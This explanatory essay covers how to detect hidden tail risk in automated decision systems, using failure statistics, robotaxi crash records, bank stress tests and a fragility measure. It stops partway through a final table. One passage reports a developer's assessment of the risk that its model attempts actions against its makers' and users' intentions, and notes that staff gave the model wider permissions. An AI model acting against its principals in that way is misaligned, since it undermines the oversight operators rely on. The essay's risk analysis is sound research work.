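# Detecting hidden risk in automated decision systems before sudden failure

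## Why the gains from automation show before the risks

An automated decision system is software that makes or carries out decisions with little or no human review of each one. Lenders use them to approve credit, trading firms to place orders, airlines to fly long stretches of a route, and welfare agencies to calculate what claimants owe. Organisations adopt these systems because software decides faster and more cheaply than people, and often makes fewer mistakes on routine cases. But some have failed suddenly and caused heavy losses after long periods in which the operator's figures looked good.

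Hidden risk is a chance of serious loss that doesn't show in a system's ordinary performance figures, such as accuracy, speed and cost per case. Statisticians, engineers, psychologists and financial economists have all tried to detect it before a failure. This is difficult largely because operators record the gains from automation long before the losses, so an operator can keep honest accounts and still be wrong about a system for years.

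Each automated decision produces a saving, which the operator measures, usually because it was the reason for buying the system. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a proposal from the bank Santander's AI laboratory, lists cost per transaction, processing time and error rates as the measures in standard return-on-investment calculations. A firm can measure all three within weeks. The same calculations omit harms that develop more slowly, including the departure of staff who know things nobody wrote down and the loss of spare human capacity that would cushion a software failure.

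Other figures also suggest that gains show before risks. In the survey behind McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents said that AI had improved their productivity. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index, reports that almost all leading AI developers publish scores on capability tests, but few publish scores on safety or fairness tests.

Common faults are visible. In McKinsey's survey of the year before, as summarised in IDM's *McKinsey: Few Organisations Fully Scaling AI Despite Uptake*, 51% of respondents had experienced at least one bad consequence of AI use, most often inaccuracy. Tail risk, the risk from rare outcomes with very large losses, stays hidden. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, explained how it can build up unseen among investment managers. When investors compare a manager with his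 rivals, he can look better by taking a risk that nearly always earns a little extra but very occasionally causes severe losses. Periodic reports rarely reveal this risk. He has reason to take it because his pay rises more with good returns than it falls with bad ones, and if his rivals take the same risk, he will do no worse than they do. An automated system can produce similar accounts even when nobody is concealing anything. A department records its savings every quarter, and the manager who chose the system may have left before the loss occurs.

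Sometimes the loss falls on people who don't appear in a firm's own records. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a labour market in which firms used language models (software that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) to rank real résumés, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a model drawn at random from the study's set, the share was around 20%. Part of that gap is legitimate, since firms that judge well will agree about weak candidates. But no single firm could have seen the gap from its own results, because each had a full list of interviews.

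People sometimes overrate rare losses. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), a paper on software agents that work on databases, contrasts benefits that build up over many successes with costs that come suddenly and are hard to reverse, such as a deleted production database. It adds that one conspicuous failure can put users off automation more than the likelihood of such a failure warrants. But that reaction comes after the failure, so it does not help an operator who has not yet had one.

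### An illustration: saving $1 at a time

Suppose a system saves $1 on each decision, but each decision also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $5 million loss. The average loss is $5 per decision, so even after the $1 saving, the operator is on average $4 worse off each time.

The chance of making 100,000 decisions without the loss is 0.999999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.90. About nine in ten operators who have run the system that long have therefore saved $100,000 without a loss, and their accounts look the same as those of an operator whose system carries no such risk. Even after 690,000 decisions, a clean record is still slightly more likely than not, so it sets only a loose upper limit on the chance of a loss. Repaying the loss takes the savings from five million decisions, and the chance of making that many without a loss is under 1%.

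### Constant risk and accumulating risk

In that illustration, the millionth decision is exactly as dangerous as the first, and the loss comes without any build-up that an instrument could have detected. The chance that a loss has *already* happened rises with use, but at a steady pace of use, the risk of a loss in the coming month stays the same.

An accumulating risk is a hidden risk that makes each month more dangerous than the last. It may leave a visible trend. To find a hidden risk that stays constant, the operator has to examine the design or run a stress test, which is a calculation or trial of how the system performs under a chosen severe condition.

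Results alone are a poor way to tell a growing risk from a constant one. Suppose two systems each start with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per decision, and in one of them that chance doubles every 100,000 decisions. After the first 100,000 decisions, the system with growing risk has an 87% chance of a clean record, compared with 90% for the system with constant risk. After 300,000, the gap is wider, at 36% and 74%, but by then each decision in the system with growing risk is eight times as dangerous as at the start.

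Hidden risk grows in four main ways, and they often go together.

The owner of a system that works well hands it more decisions, larger sums and wider permissions, so exposure rises. The system in the illustration would produce a loss about every three years at 1,000 decisions a day, and about every ten days at 100,000. Counts of past failures seldom show whether exposure or something else has changed. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. More use, more diligent reporting or more dangerous systems could each explain the rise, and without a denominator the count can't be used to tell which does. Stanford HAI also finds that the standardised data needed to track progress in fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist.

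A safety margin is the distance between a system's normal working state and the state in which it fails, such as spare capital, time or altitude. Operators who see good results are tempted to use it up. Rajan saw this in banks, which lost their simplest business to the markets and, under competition, moved towards assets they could not sell quickly. A margin can also shrink without anyone deciding to use it, through drift, which is a change over time in a system's inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. This happens when a lender's model was trained on borrowers in a boom and is now used on borrowers in a slump. A system with a thin margin is fragile, meaning that harm grows faster than the size of the shock that causes it. Some systems also recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near the point where they lose stability. This effect, called critical slowing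 down, is one of the few signs of a shrinking margin that a person could in principle measure from outside.

Automation weakens the human fallback, the people whom an organisation expects to notice an automated system's failure and take over. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites the "lumberjack" analogy from research on human operators: as the level of automation rises, routine performance improves, but people watch less closely and respond worse to failures. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues describe a similar process inside firms and call it automation debt. Each step of a loan application, for example, may be safe to automate on its own, but as more steps are automated, dependencies multiply and the manual alternatives deteriorate. Their protocol raises a warning when software does at least 80% of a process, weighted by time, but drops the warning if a regulator requires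 a human at some step. That exemption assumes the human can still do the job. The protocol's default settings also assume that the risk to a firm's resilience falls each year as AI becomes more reliable, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that manual alternatives deteriorate. The settings come from consensus among the laboratory's own experts, and a comparison with past automation decisions has no results yet.

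Systems come to depend on the same parts, so a single fault can make many of them fail at once. This is called a common-mode failure, and it defeats the usual remedy of having one system check or replace another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on language models that write and test software, describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Programs written by language models also fail in similar ways. In another experiment that the paper describes, with twelve models and 224 problems, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent.

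Kim and colleagues measured shared error across more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. A single tempting wrong option could raise that figure, so the comparison with chance probably overstates how similar the models are. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies and designs, which is the more worrying result. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy, and reported that harder questions explained little of it. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from three companies, though some answers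 may have leaked into the training data.

*Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, models this by dividing error into a common part and an individual part and assuming that progress removes the individual part faster. As an illustration, suppose a model errs on 10% of cases, including 2% on which every model errs, and an equally good model checks it. About 27% of the errors get past the checker. If progress cuts the total error rate to 4% but leaves the common 2% unchanged, about 51% of the errors get past, even though undetected errors fall from 2.7% to 2.0% of all cases.

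### Splitting expected harm into three parts

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a formula that keeps the quality of a system apart from the way an organisation uses it:

expected loss per decision = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails on a decision. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure becomes harm, given a level of automation A between 0 and 1. E[S | H] is the average loss when harm occurs. If harm can come only from a failure, multiplying the first two terms gives the chance of harm, and multiplying that by the average loss gives the expected loss. The formula also assumes that the level of automation does not change P(F).

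If every bad output the system carries out does harm, the middle term is the share of bad outputs that nobody stops. An operator can reduce that share by detecting bad outputs faster and by having the power to override or halt the system. Srivastava and Sah set A by the weakest of these safeguards, reasoning that one gap is enough to let a failure through.

In one invented example, a lender's model fails on 3% of applications, with an average loss of $50,000 when harm results. With almost no human review, 85% of failures go through, and the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per decision. If reviewers catch 85% of failures, the expected loss falls to $225.

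The same figures show how risk can rise even as accuracy improves. Suppose the lender with reviews buys a model that fails half as often, on 1.5% of applications, and stops the reviews because of that improvement. The expected loss becomes 0.015 × 0.85 × $50,000, or about $638, nearly triple what it was before.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has described something similar in its own product. In April 2026 it judged Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released (roughly, the least inclined to act against the intentions of its makers and users) and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous climbs. Anthropic's staff had come to use the model broadly, often with wider permissions and less frequent human interaction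 than earlier models had. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separates, much as above, the chance that the model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds, and rates the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In September, in the safety document for two later models, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. All of these are the developer's judgements, not measured frequencies.

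Nobody appears to have tested Srivastava and Sah's formula, which they call the Bayesian framework, on data. They leave that to future work and estimate that a credible test would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from lightly automated systems, plus a count of the deployments that produced them. They also concede that automation might change P(F), for instance if highly automated systems get more testing or meet more unusual cases. The formula also gives only an average. The unreviewed lender would have about 25 harmful errors in every 1,000 applications, so its risk would hardly be hidden. A shared fault that makes scattered errors happen all at once can leave the average unchanged while making the worst month far worse.

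The split still helps an operator decide what to record. Srivastava and Sah recommend logging near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a failure that a reviewer caught in time. In the $1 illustration, the one-in-a-million chance of a loss could come from ten failures per million decisions, nine of which reviewers catch. Near misses would then be nine times as common as losses and would usually appear sooner. But if the reviewers grew careless and caught only five, the log would show fewer near misses while losses became five times as likely. An operator could mistake the falling count for an improvement, so the log needs a separate estimate of the total number of failures.

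### Four questions for any warning

An early-warning indicator is a measurement meant to change before a failure, while there is time to act. Answering four questions shows how useful an indicator is, and the same questions apply equally to stress tests and past failures.

1. What does the signal measure? An accuracy score bears on P(F) and is no guide to whether people still catch the failures, or to how large a loss could be.
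2. How early did it come, or could it have come? Lead time is the time between a warning and the failure it warns of. Ten minutes is ample for a program that can halt itself and useless to a committee that meets monthly.
3. How often is it wrong? It can miss a failure, or it can give a false alarm, a warning that no failure follows.
4. Did anyone act on it?

Warning indicators are harder to rely on when failures are rare. If a system fails on one day in a thousand, an indicator that catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm on only 1% of other days will still produce about eleven false alarms for each true one. After that many false alarms, staff may well ignore a real warning. It is also hard to tell which warnings were correct, because an operator who responds by shutting the system down may prevent the failure, making the warning look like another false alarm.

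## What a record without failures can prove

Many operators have no warning indicator to evaluate, only a long record without failures. They can use that record to find an upper limit on the failure rate with a short calculation.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of failure on each trial, where a trial may be a decision, a mile or an hour. If the trials are independent and p never changes, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The highest p left standing solves

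(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100,000 decisions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 100,000.

This bound is a weak guarantee when failures are expensive. The system that saves $1 a decision and risks a $5 million loss saves money overall only if the loss occurs less than once in five million decisions. Its operator would need 15 million decisions without a loss to show that from a clean record alone. The bound also doesn't mean that the true rate is 95% likely to lie below it, since that probability also depends on what the operator had reason to believe beforehand.

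How long a test must run depends on the requirement. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites thresholds of one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one in a billion flight hours for aircraft. By the rule of three, a robot must handle 30,000 items without a failure to show that it meets its threshold, which is feasible. An aircraft must fly for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

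### From 275 million miles to today's robotaxis

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their finding that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it matched the human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would be too few. RAND concluded that developers needed other ways to test safety.

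The length of the test depends on what is counted. Driverless Future, a blog, objected that RAND had counted deaths, although one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead would lengthen the test by about 9%. But a crash often involves more than one vehicle, so crashes per mile understate how often any one driver is in a crash. Correcting for that would shorten the test.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost reaching RAND's 275 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Waymo doesn't report deaths separately. It says it has too few miles to judge them, and it groups fatal crashes with crashes that cause serious injury. A test planned from the start to allow one death would need about 435 million miles instead of 275 million.

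For serious crashes as a whole, the evidence is strong. Waymo's rate is 95% below its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, which works out to about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. The count could rise a little, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report.

Waymo has recorded no serious crashes in three cities, so the rule of three applies directly. The bounds and expected crash counts below come from Waymo's mileage and benchmarks.

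| City | Miles driven (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Upper bound for Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

All three records are perfect, but only the Los Angeles record is convincing by itself. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of the same result.

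The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has independently checked part of the record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The researchers had to read the crash reports and judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They couldn't calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage.

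Neither set of results covers freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper also notes that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are down 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer for injuries in general, but it does not show how large the effect on deaths is.

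A record of miles without failure is also weaker evidence about faults that hit the whole fleet, because miles are not independent trials when every car runs the same software. A bad update could confuse a thousand cars in one afternoon, so the relevant number of trials is closer to the number of updates, or of days in service, than to the number of miles. A thousand days without such an event give an upper bound on the rate of about one a year, however many cars were on the road.

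### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Even if aircraft meet the requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concludes that testing alone cannot show that software meets requirements of this kind, even if every test succeeds.

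They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a stated belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose the observer starts out knowing nothing and then sees a program run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer starts out knowing almost nothing about a system's failure rate, a period without failure gives an even chance that the system will run for the same length of time again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of another billion. To have even odds on a billion hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but needs even odds on a million must be nearly convinced before the test begins that the system can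 run that long.

Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, the total running time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testers tend to find first the faults that cause frequent failures. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

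*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that some people cited arguments like theirs to defend certifying systems without demonstrating such reliability. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in ten million, and the limit for a newer reactor design was one in a billion.

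They also said they had not set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Cheap computing had made far longer simulated tests possible. But a simulated test is only as good as the simulator and the program that checks the results, and He and colleagues warn that differences between simulation and reality can lead engineers to underestimate risk.

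### Prior evidence, redundancy and smaller events

If a clean record proves too little, an operator can add other evidence, such as the developer's history. An observer who starts from ignorance, treats each project as an independent trial and has seen n successes in n projects should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next product falls short is still one in twelve. This estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. By 2011 they saw more promise in evidence that a program contains no relevant faults, such as a mathematical proof, because such a program will not fail however long it runs. But a proof can contain errors, and it covers only a formal description of the program and its surroundings.

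Redundancy reduces failures by less than multiplying the programs' failure rates would imply, because separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson's experiment found. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, a rate testers can check with a few thousand trials. If the failures are independent, both programs fail together on one input in a million. But if 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of those and on no others, both fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds clear evidence that diverse versions bring some gain in reliability, but no agreement on how much. To measure the overlap directly, testers would have to observe the joint failures, which are the rare events they were trying to avoid waiting for.

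Testers can also break a rare event into more frequent ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to automatic emergency braking, where the danger is that a car brakes needlessly and another hits it from behind. If one in 100 needless brakings causes a collision, the permitted rate of needless braking is 100 times the permitted rate of collisions, and the test is 100 times shorter.

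They then divide the braking itself into two steps. The car must first wrongly predict a collision, and the software must then decide to brake:

rate of needless braking = rate of false predictions × chance of braking after a false prediction

Suppose the target is one needless braking per million miles, and false predictions come once every 1,000 miles. The engineers must show that fewer than one in 1,000 false predictions leads to braking, which takes about 3,000 false predictions with no braking. Collecting those on the road takes three million miles, as long as the direct test. The division saves time only if the predictions come from another source, such as running the new software on recordings from older cars. The engineers must then show that the recordings produce the same kinds of false predictions as driving the new car would, a problem Betschinske and colleagues list as unsolved.

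One assessment of ten ways to shorten road tests found that all had gaps or serious shortcomings and that none could replace road testing entirely. Engineers can also sample rare events deliberately in simulation, or extrapolate from risk scores on ordinary runs, but their conclusions then depend on a model as well as on the record.

### When the risk is growing

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate. But a system that makes 100,000 decisions a month might have a failure rate that starts at one in ten million and doubles every month.

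| Clean months so far | Chance of a record this clean | Upper bound from the rule of three, per million decisions | True rate in the latest month, per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 53% | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 28% | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 8% | 3.8 | 12.8 |

After five months the record is probably clean, and the bound of 6 in a million is correct. But by month eight the true rate is 12.8 in a million, more than double that bound. Updating the bound makes the error larger, because the bound falls with each clean month while the true rate doubles. The true rate passes the updated bound in month seven, when 28% of operators still have a clean record and therefore a bound that is too low. The method is supposed to give at most 5% of operators a bound that is too low.

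The bound is still valid for the *average* rate over the whole record, but it is a mistake to read it as a bound on the current rate or as a forecast. Littlewood and Strigini's formula, which also assumes a constant rate, would give an operator with five months without a failure an even chance of five more, when the real chance is about one in 20,000.

Using only recent data does not help. The latest month has only 100,000 decisions, so its bound is 30 in a million, which is too loose to reveal the growth. A count of failures also gives no advance warning, because it stays at zero until the first failure happens. To detect this kind of risk before a failure, the operator has to measure something that happens more often than failure and increases with the risk.

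### What still counts after a software update

A software update can suddenly change the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. The only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix from the failure record, they argued, is to run the program for a long time afterwards. Betschinske and colleagues' test procedure is similarly strict. A test fails if dangerous behaviour appears before the planned distance is complete. Depending on how severe the behaviour could be, the engineers must then change the system and start a new test. They are not allowed to simply extend the failed test, because that would give an unsafe system extra chances to pass.

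Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too little data for each. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's effect on road safety so far, but the pooled record is a poor guide to the newest release. Waymo (2026) had counted about 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove some 50 million in the next three months. If the company replaced its software every month, each release would cover about 17 million miles. With no serious crash in that distance, the upper bound on the serious-crash rate would be 0.18 per million miles, barely under the human benchmark of 0.21. RAND's figure for deaths is 16 times that distance.

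Waymo therefore relies on other evidence before a release, including simulations. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers involved with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the study included only crashes that humans had caused, so it could not reveal a new kind of crash that only the software would cause.

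Some evidence collected before a software update stays more useful afterwards than the rest. Facts about the surroundings, such as how often it rains, remain valid because the software doesn't affect them. Recordings of past journeys are still useful as test inputs, although they can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a car that behaved differently. Tests of an individual part still count if neither the part nor the way the system uses it has changed. A history of good updates is modest evidence that the next one will be good. After 20 in a row, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula still gives the next update about a 5% chance of being bad. Miles driven without a failure before the update count only to the extent that engineers can show the update didn't change the relevant behaviour.

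## Measuring fragility by changing the size of the shock

A record without failures contains little information about conditions the system has never faced. A stress test can cover conditions such as a deep recession or a sudden rise in workload, but the result applies only to the severity the tester chose. A slightly larger shock may do far more harm. Testers can check for this by repeating the test with slightly smaller and slightly larger shocks.

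### Why a single stress test can mislead

The French-Belgian bank Dexia passed a stress test of 90 European banks in July 2011. The test used a 5% benchmark for the core Tier 1 ratio, which compares a bank's most reliable capital with its assets, weighted by risk. Dexia's ratio fell only from 12.1% to 10.4% in the worst case, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*. De Groen's *A closer look at Dexia* notes that it ranked 12th of the 90. Dexia took a government bailout 86 days after passing (Value Investing World, 2011). The European Banking Authority (2011), which coordinated the test, had recommended that supervisors obtain recovery plans by 15 October from banks below the benchmark. Dexia did not have to submit a plan because it had passed, and its bailout came six days before that deadline.

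Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reports the European Commission's reply that markets for government debt had worsened since July. If so, Dexia's pass held only for conditions close to those tested.

An earlier American stress test was itself flawed. A regulator used it to help set capital requirements for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Frame, Gerardi and Willen call the experience "a spectacular failure". The regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, and its scenario for house prices was too mild. Each mistake made the test greatly underestimate losses.

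*A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Taleb, Canetti and colleagues, 2012) describes a more general weakness of stress tests. Most cover very few scenarios, and testers often present the result as a pass or a fail. The testers may have a feel for how much a small change in the scenario would matter, but the people who make decisions from the result usually don't.

### The calculation

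Their remedy, in a working paper that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published but did not adopt as policy, needs only two more runs of the same test:

H = [f(a − d) + f(a + d)]/2 − f(a)

Here f is the outcome, a is the shock in the original test, and d is a small change in the shock. If each extra unit of shock does the same damage, the harsher shock adds as much damage as the milder one avoids, and H is zero. If each extra unit does more damage than the last, the harsher shock adds more damage than the milder one avoids.

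A negative H indicates fragility when f is something good, such as profit or capital, and a positive H does when f is a harm, such as debt or delay. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) gives an invented example in which a government expects unemployment of 9% and a deficit of 200 billion. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%. Those two deficits average 312.5 billion, so H is +112.5 billion if f is the deficit and −112.5 billion if f is the budget balance. This means that if unemployment is equally likely to be 8% or 10%, the deficit will on average be 112.5 billion larger than forecast.

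For small changes, H is about d²/2 times the second derivative of f, which measures how fast the slope of the curve is changing. Doubling d therefore makes H about four times as large, so comparing two systems is fair only if testers changed the shock by comparable amounts. Taleb and West (2022) also relate H to the second derivative in *Working With Convex Responses*, which applies the same formula to cancer treatment.

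Taleb and colleagues set out the procedure in five steps.

1. Run the stress test and record the outcome.
2. Construct two more scenarios, one milder and one harsher by the same amount. The usual amount is the mean deviation of the variable, which is the average distance between its values and their mean.
3. Calculate the outcome in both.
4. Calculate H.
5. Draw conclusions and, if H shows fragility, repeat the procedure with a different shock or a different d.

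They concede that there is no obvious rule for when to stop repeating it.

### Twelve American banks

Taleb and colleagues tried the method on 12 large, unnamed American banks. The scenario was near-zero economic growth from 2012 to 2016, which would leave output 10 percentage points below the IMF's forecast. They put the chance of this at about 4%, based on the record of advanced countries since 1980. They used each bank's Tier 1 ratio as the outcome, a slightly broader measure of capital than the one in Dexia's test.

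Bank 1 ended the ordinary test with a ratio of 1.639%. When output was 1.5 percentage points higher, the ratio was 2.835%, and when output was 1.5 points lower, it was 0.373%. So

H = (2.835 + 0.373)/2 − 1.639 = −0.035

The negative sign means that Bank 1 is fragile to economic growth, but only slightly. It loses 1.27 points more capital in the harsher scenario than in the original, and 1.20 points less in the milder one. Its bigger problem is the 9.6 points it loses in the original scenario.

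The calculation matters more when it changes how the banks rank. Bank 6 had the second-worst result in the ordinary test, and Bank 3 was in the middle. Taleb and colleagues then changed credit growth, credit losses and income together, by two mean deviations in each direction.

| | Bank 3 | Bank 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital lost in the ordinary test (points) | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Rank in the ordinary test (1 = worst) | 7 | 2 |
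| Further loss if all three factors are worse (points) | 19.5 | 3.1 |
| Gain if all three are better (points) | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| H | −6.6 | −0.7 |
| Rank on H (1 = most fragile) | 2 | 10 |

In the harsher scenario, Bank 3 loses 28 points of capital in total and Bank 6 loses 18. A supervisor who saw only the ordinary result would have worried about Bank 6 instead. When the shock is to economic growth alone, Bank 3 ranks first for fragility and Bank 6 ranks eighth.

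Taleb and colleagues' figures show only weak agreement between the rankings from the ordinary test and H, although they say the rankings tend to agree, with several exceptions. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.24 for shocks to growth and 0.15 for the combined shocks. H therefore adds information to the ordinary test, but these correlations don't show that the information is correct.

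Rankings on H also depend on which shock the tester varies. Bank 6 looks sturdy in the table, but it was the most fragile of the 12 to a trading income shock, which was not among the three factors in the combined test. Bank 11 was the least fragile to economic growth, with a positive H, although it had the fourth-worst ordinary result. In the model, credit losses shrink a bank's assets and so reduce the capital it needs, and for a few banks this reduction grew faster than the damage from the losses.

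Varying one factor at a time can miss most of the fragility. For all 12 banks, the combined shock gave a more negative H than the sum of the results for the three factors separately. Bank 2's separate results add up to −2.9, but its combined result was −12.3. These figures are hard to reconcile with Taleb and West's claim that adding effects together works for several variables "without any loss of effectiveness".

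The working paper also applied the method to the public debt of seven countries and found all of them fragile to slow growth. In the most fragile country, growth two mean deviations worse than the central scenario added 80.1% of national income to the debt, while an equal improvement removed 63.1%. Because debt is a harm, fragility gives a positive H, which here is +8.5.

### Why accelerating damage points to tail risk

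Taleb and Douady define fragility as how much a system's expected losses beyond some threshold increase when bad conditions become more variable. Their theorem covers outcomes that depend on an outside source of stress, as a bank's capital depends on share prices. If the outcome worsens at a steady rate under moderate stress and at an increasing rate under severe stress, it is more fragile than the source of stress itself, provided the threshold is far enough into the tail. On a bell curve, the threshold must be at least about 1.6 standard deviations below the average.

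An analyst who underestimates how much share prices vary will therefore underestimate the bank's extreme losses even more. But the analyst can detect this sensitivity by looking at how the bank's losses change as share prices fall further, without knowing how likely each fall is. Taleb and colleagues compare the method to measuring a child with an inaccurate tape, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing.

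Taleb and Douady also explain why fragility tends to stay hidden. The earth has about three million earthquakes below magnitude 2 every year. If damage to a house were proportional to the size of each tremor, the small ones would have destroyed it long ago. Anything that has survived many small shocks must therefore suffer disproportionately from large ones. The same reasoning suggests that an automated system's losses would show in its ordinary monthly figures if they were proportional to the size of each shock, and that the losses missing from those figures are the ones that grow faster than the shock.

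Dexia is their example of tail risk that a stress test failed to show. A bank that has tested a 15% fall in the stock market should repeat the test at 10% and 20%. If going from 15% to 20% adds more to its losses than going from 15% to 10% removes, its risk increases in the tail. They suggest testing falls of 25% and 30% as well.

They give no calculation for Dexia, and they say it got into distress "a few days" after passing the stress test. The European Banking Authority's *EU-wide stress testing 2011* (2011) dates the results to 15 July, so the real interval was nearly three months. A warning that early would have been useful, but it isn't clear that H would have provided one. The test did not include a default by a euro-area government, as FIRSTonline points out. It also assumed that the bank's balance sheet would stay fixed, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia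 Capital Update*. This rules out forced sales, in which a bank must sell assets quickly, drives down their price and then has to sell more. Taleb and colleagues give forced sales as one of the main reasons that losses accelerate, so the test may have left out the curvature that H would have measured. Outsiders couldn't have checked, because the published results covered only a baseline and one adverse scenario, and H needs three evenly spaced points.

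### An illustration: a queue for human review

Taleb and Douady suggest a similar test for airports, which is to raise traffic by 10%, lower it by 10%, and see whether the average travelling time rises more in the first case than it falls in the second. Analysts can apply the same test to the people who review an automated system's decisions.

Suppose a lender's software decides most applications and refers the unusual ones to a team that can clear 100 cases a day. In a simple queue, where cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of work, the average time from referral to decision is

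1/(100 − arrivals) days

With 90 arrivals a day, this is 0.1 days, or 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. With 85 arrivals it is 0.067 days, and with 95 it is 0.2 days. So

H = (0.067 + 0.2)/2 − 0.1 = +0.033 days

Delay is harmful, so the positive sign shows fragility. Five extra cases a day add three times as much delay as five fewer cases remove. This imbalance appears while the team is still keeping up and the average case takes under an hour.

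| Cases referred per day | Average time (days) | H when arrivals change by 5 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.0002 |
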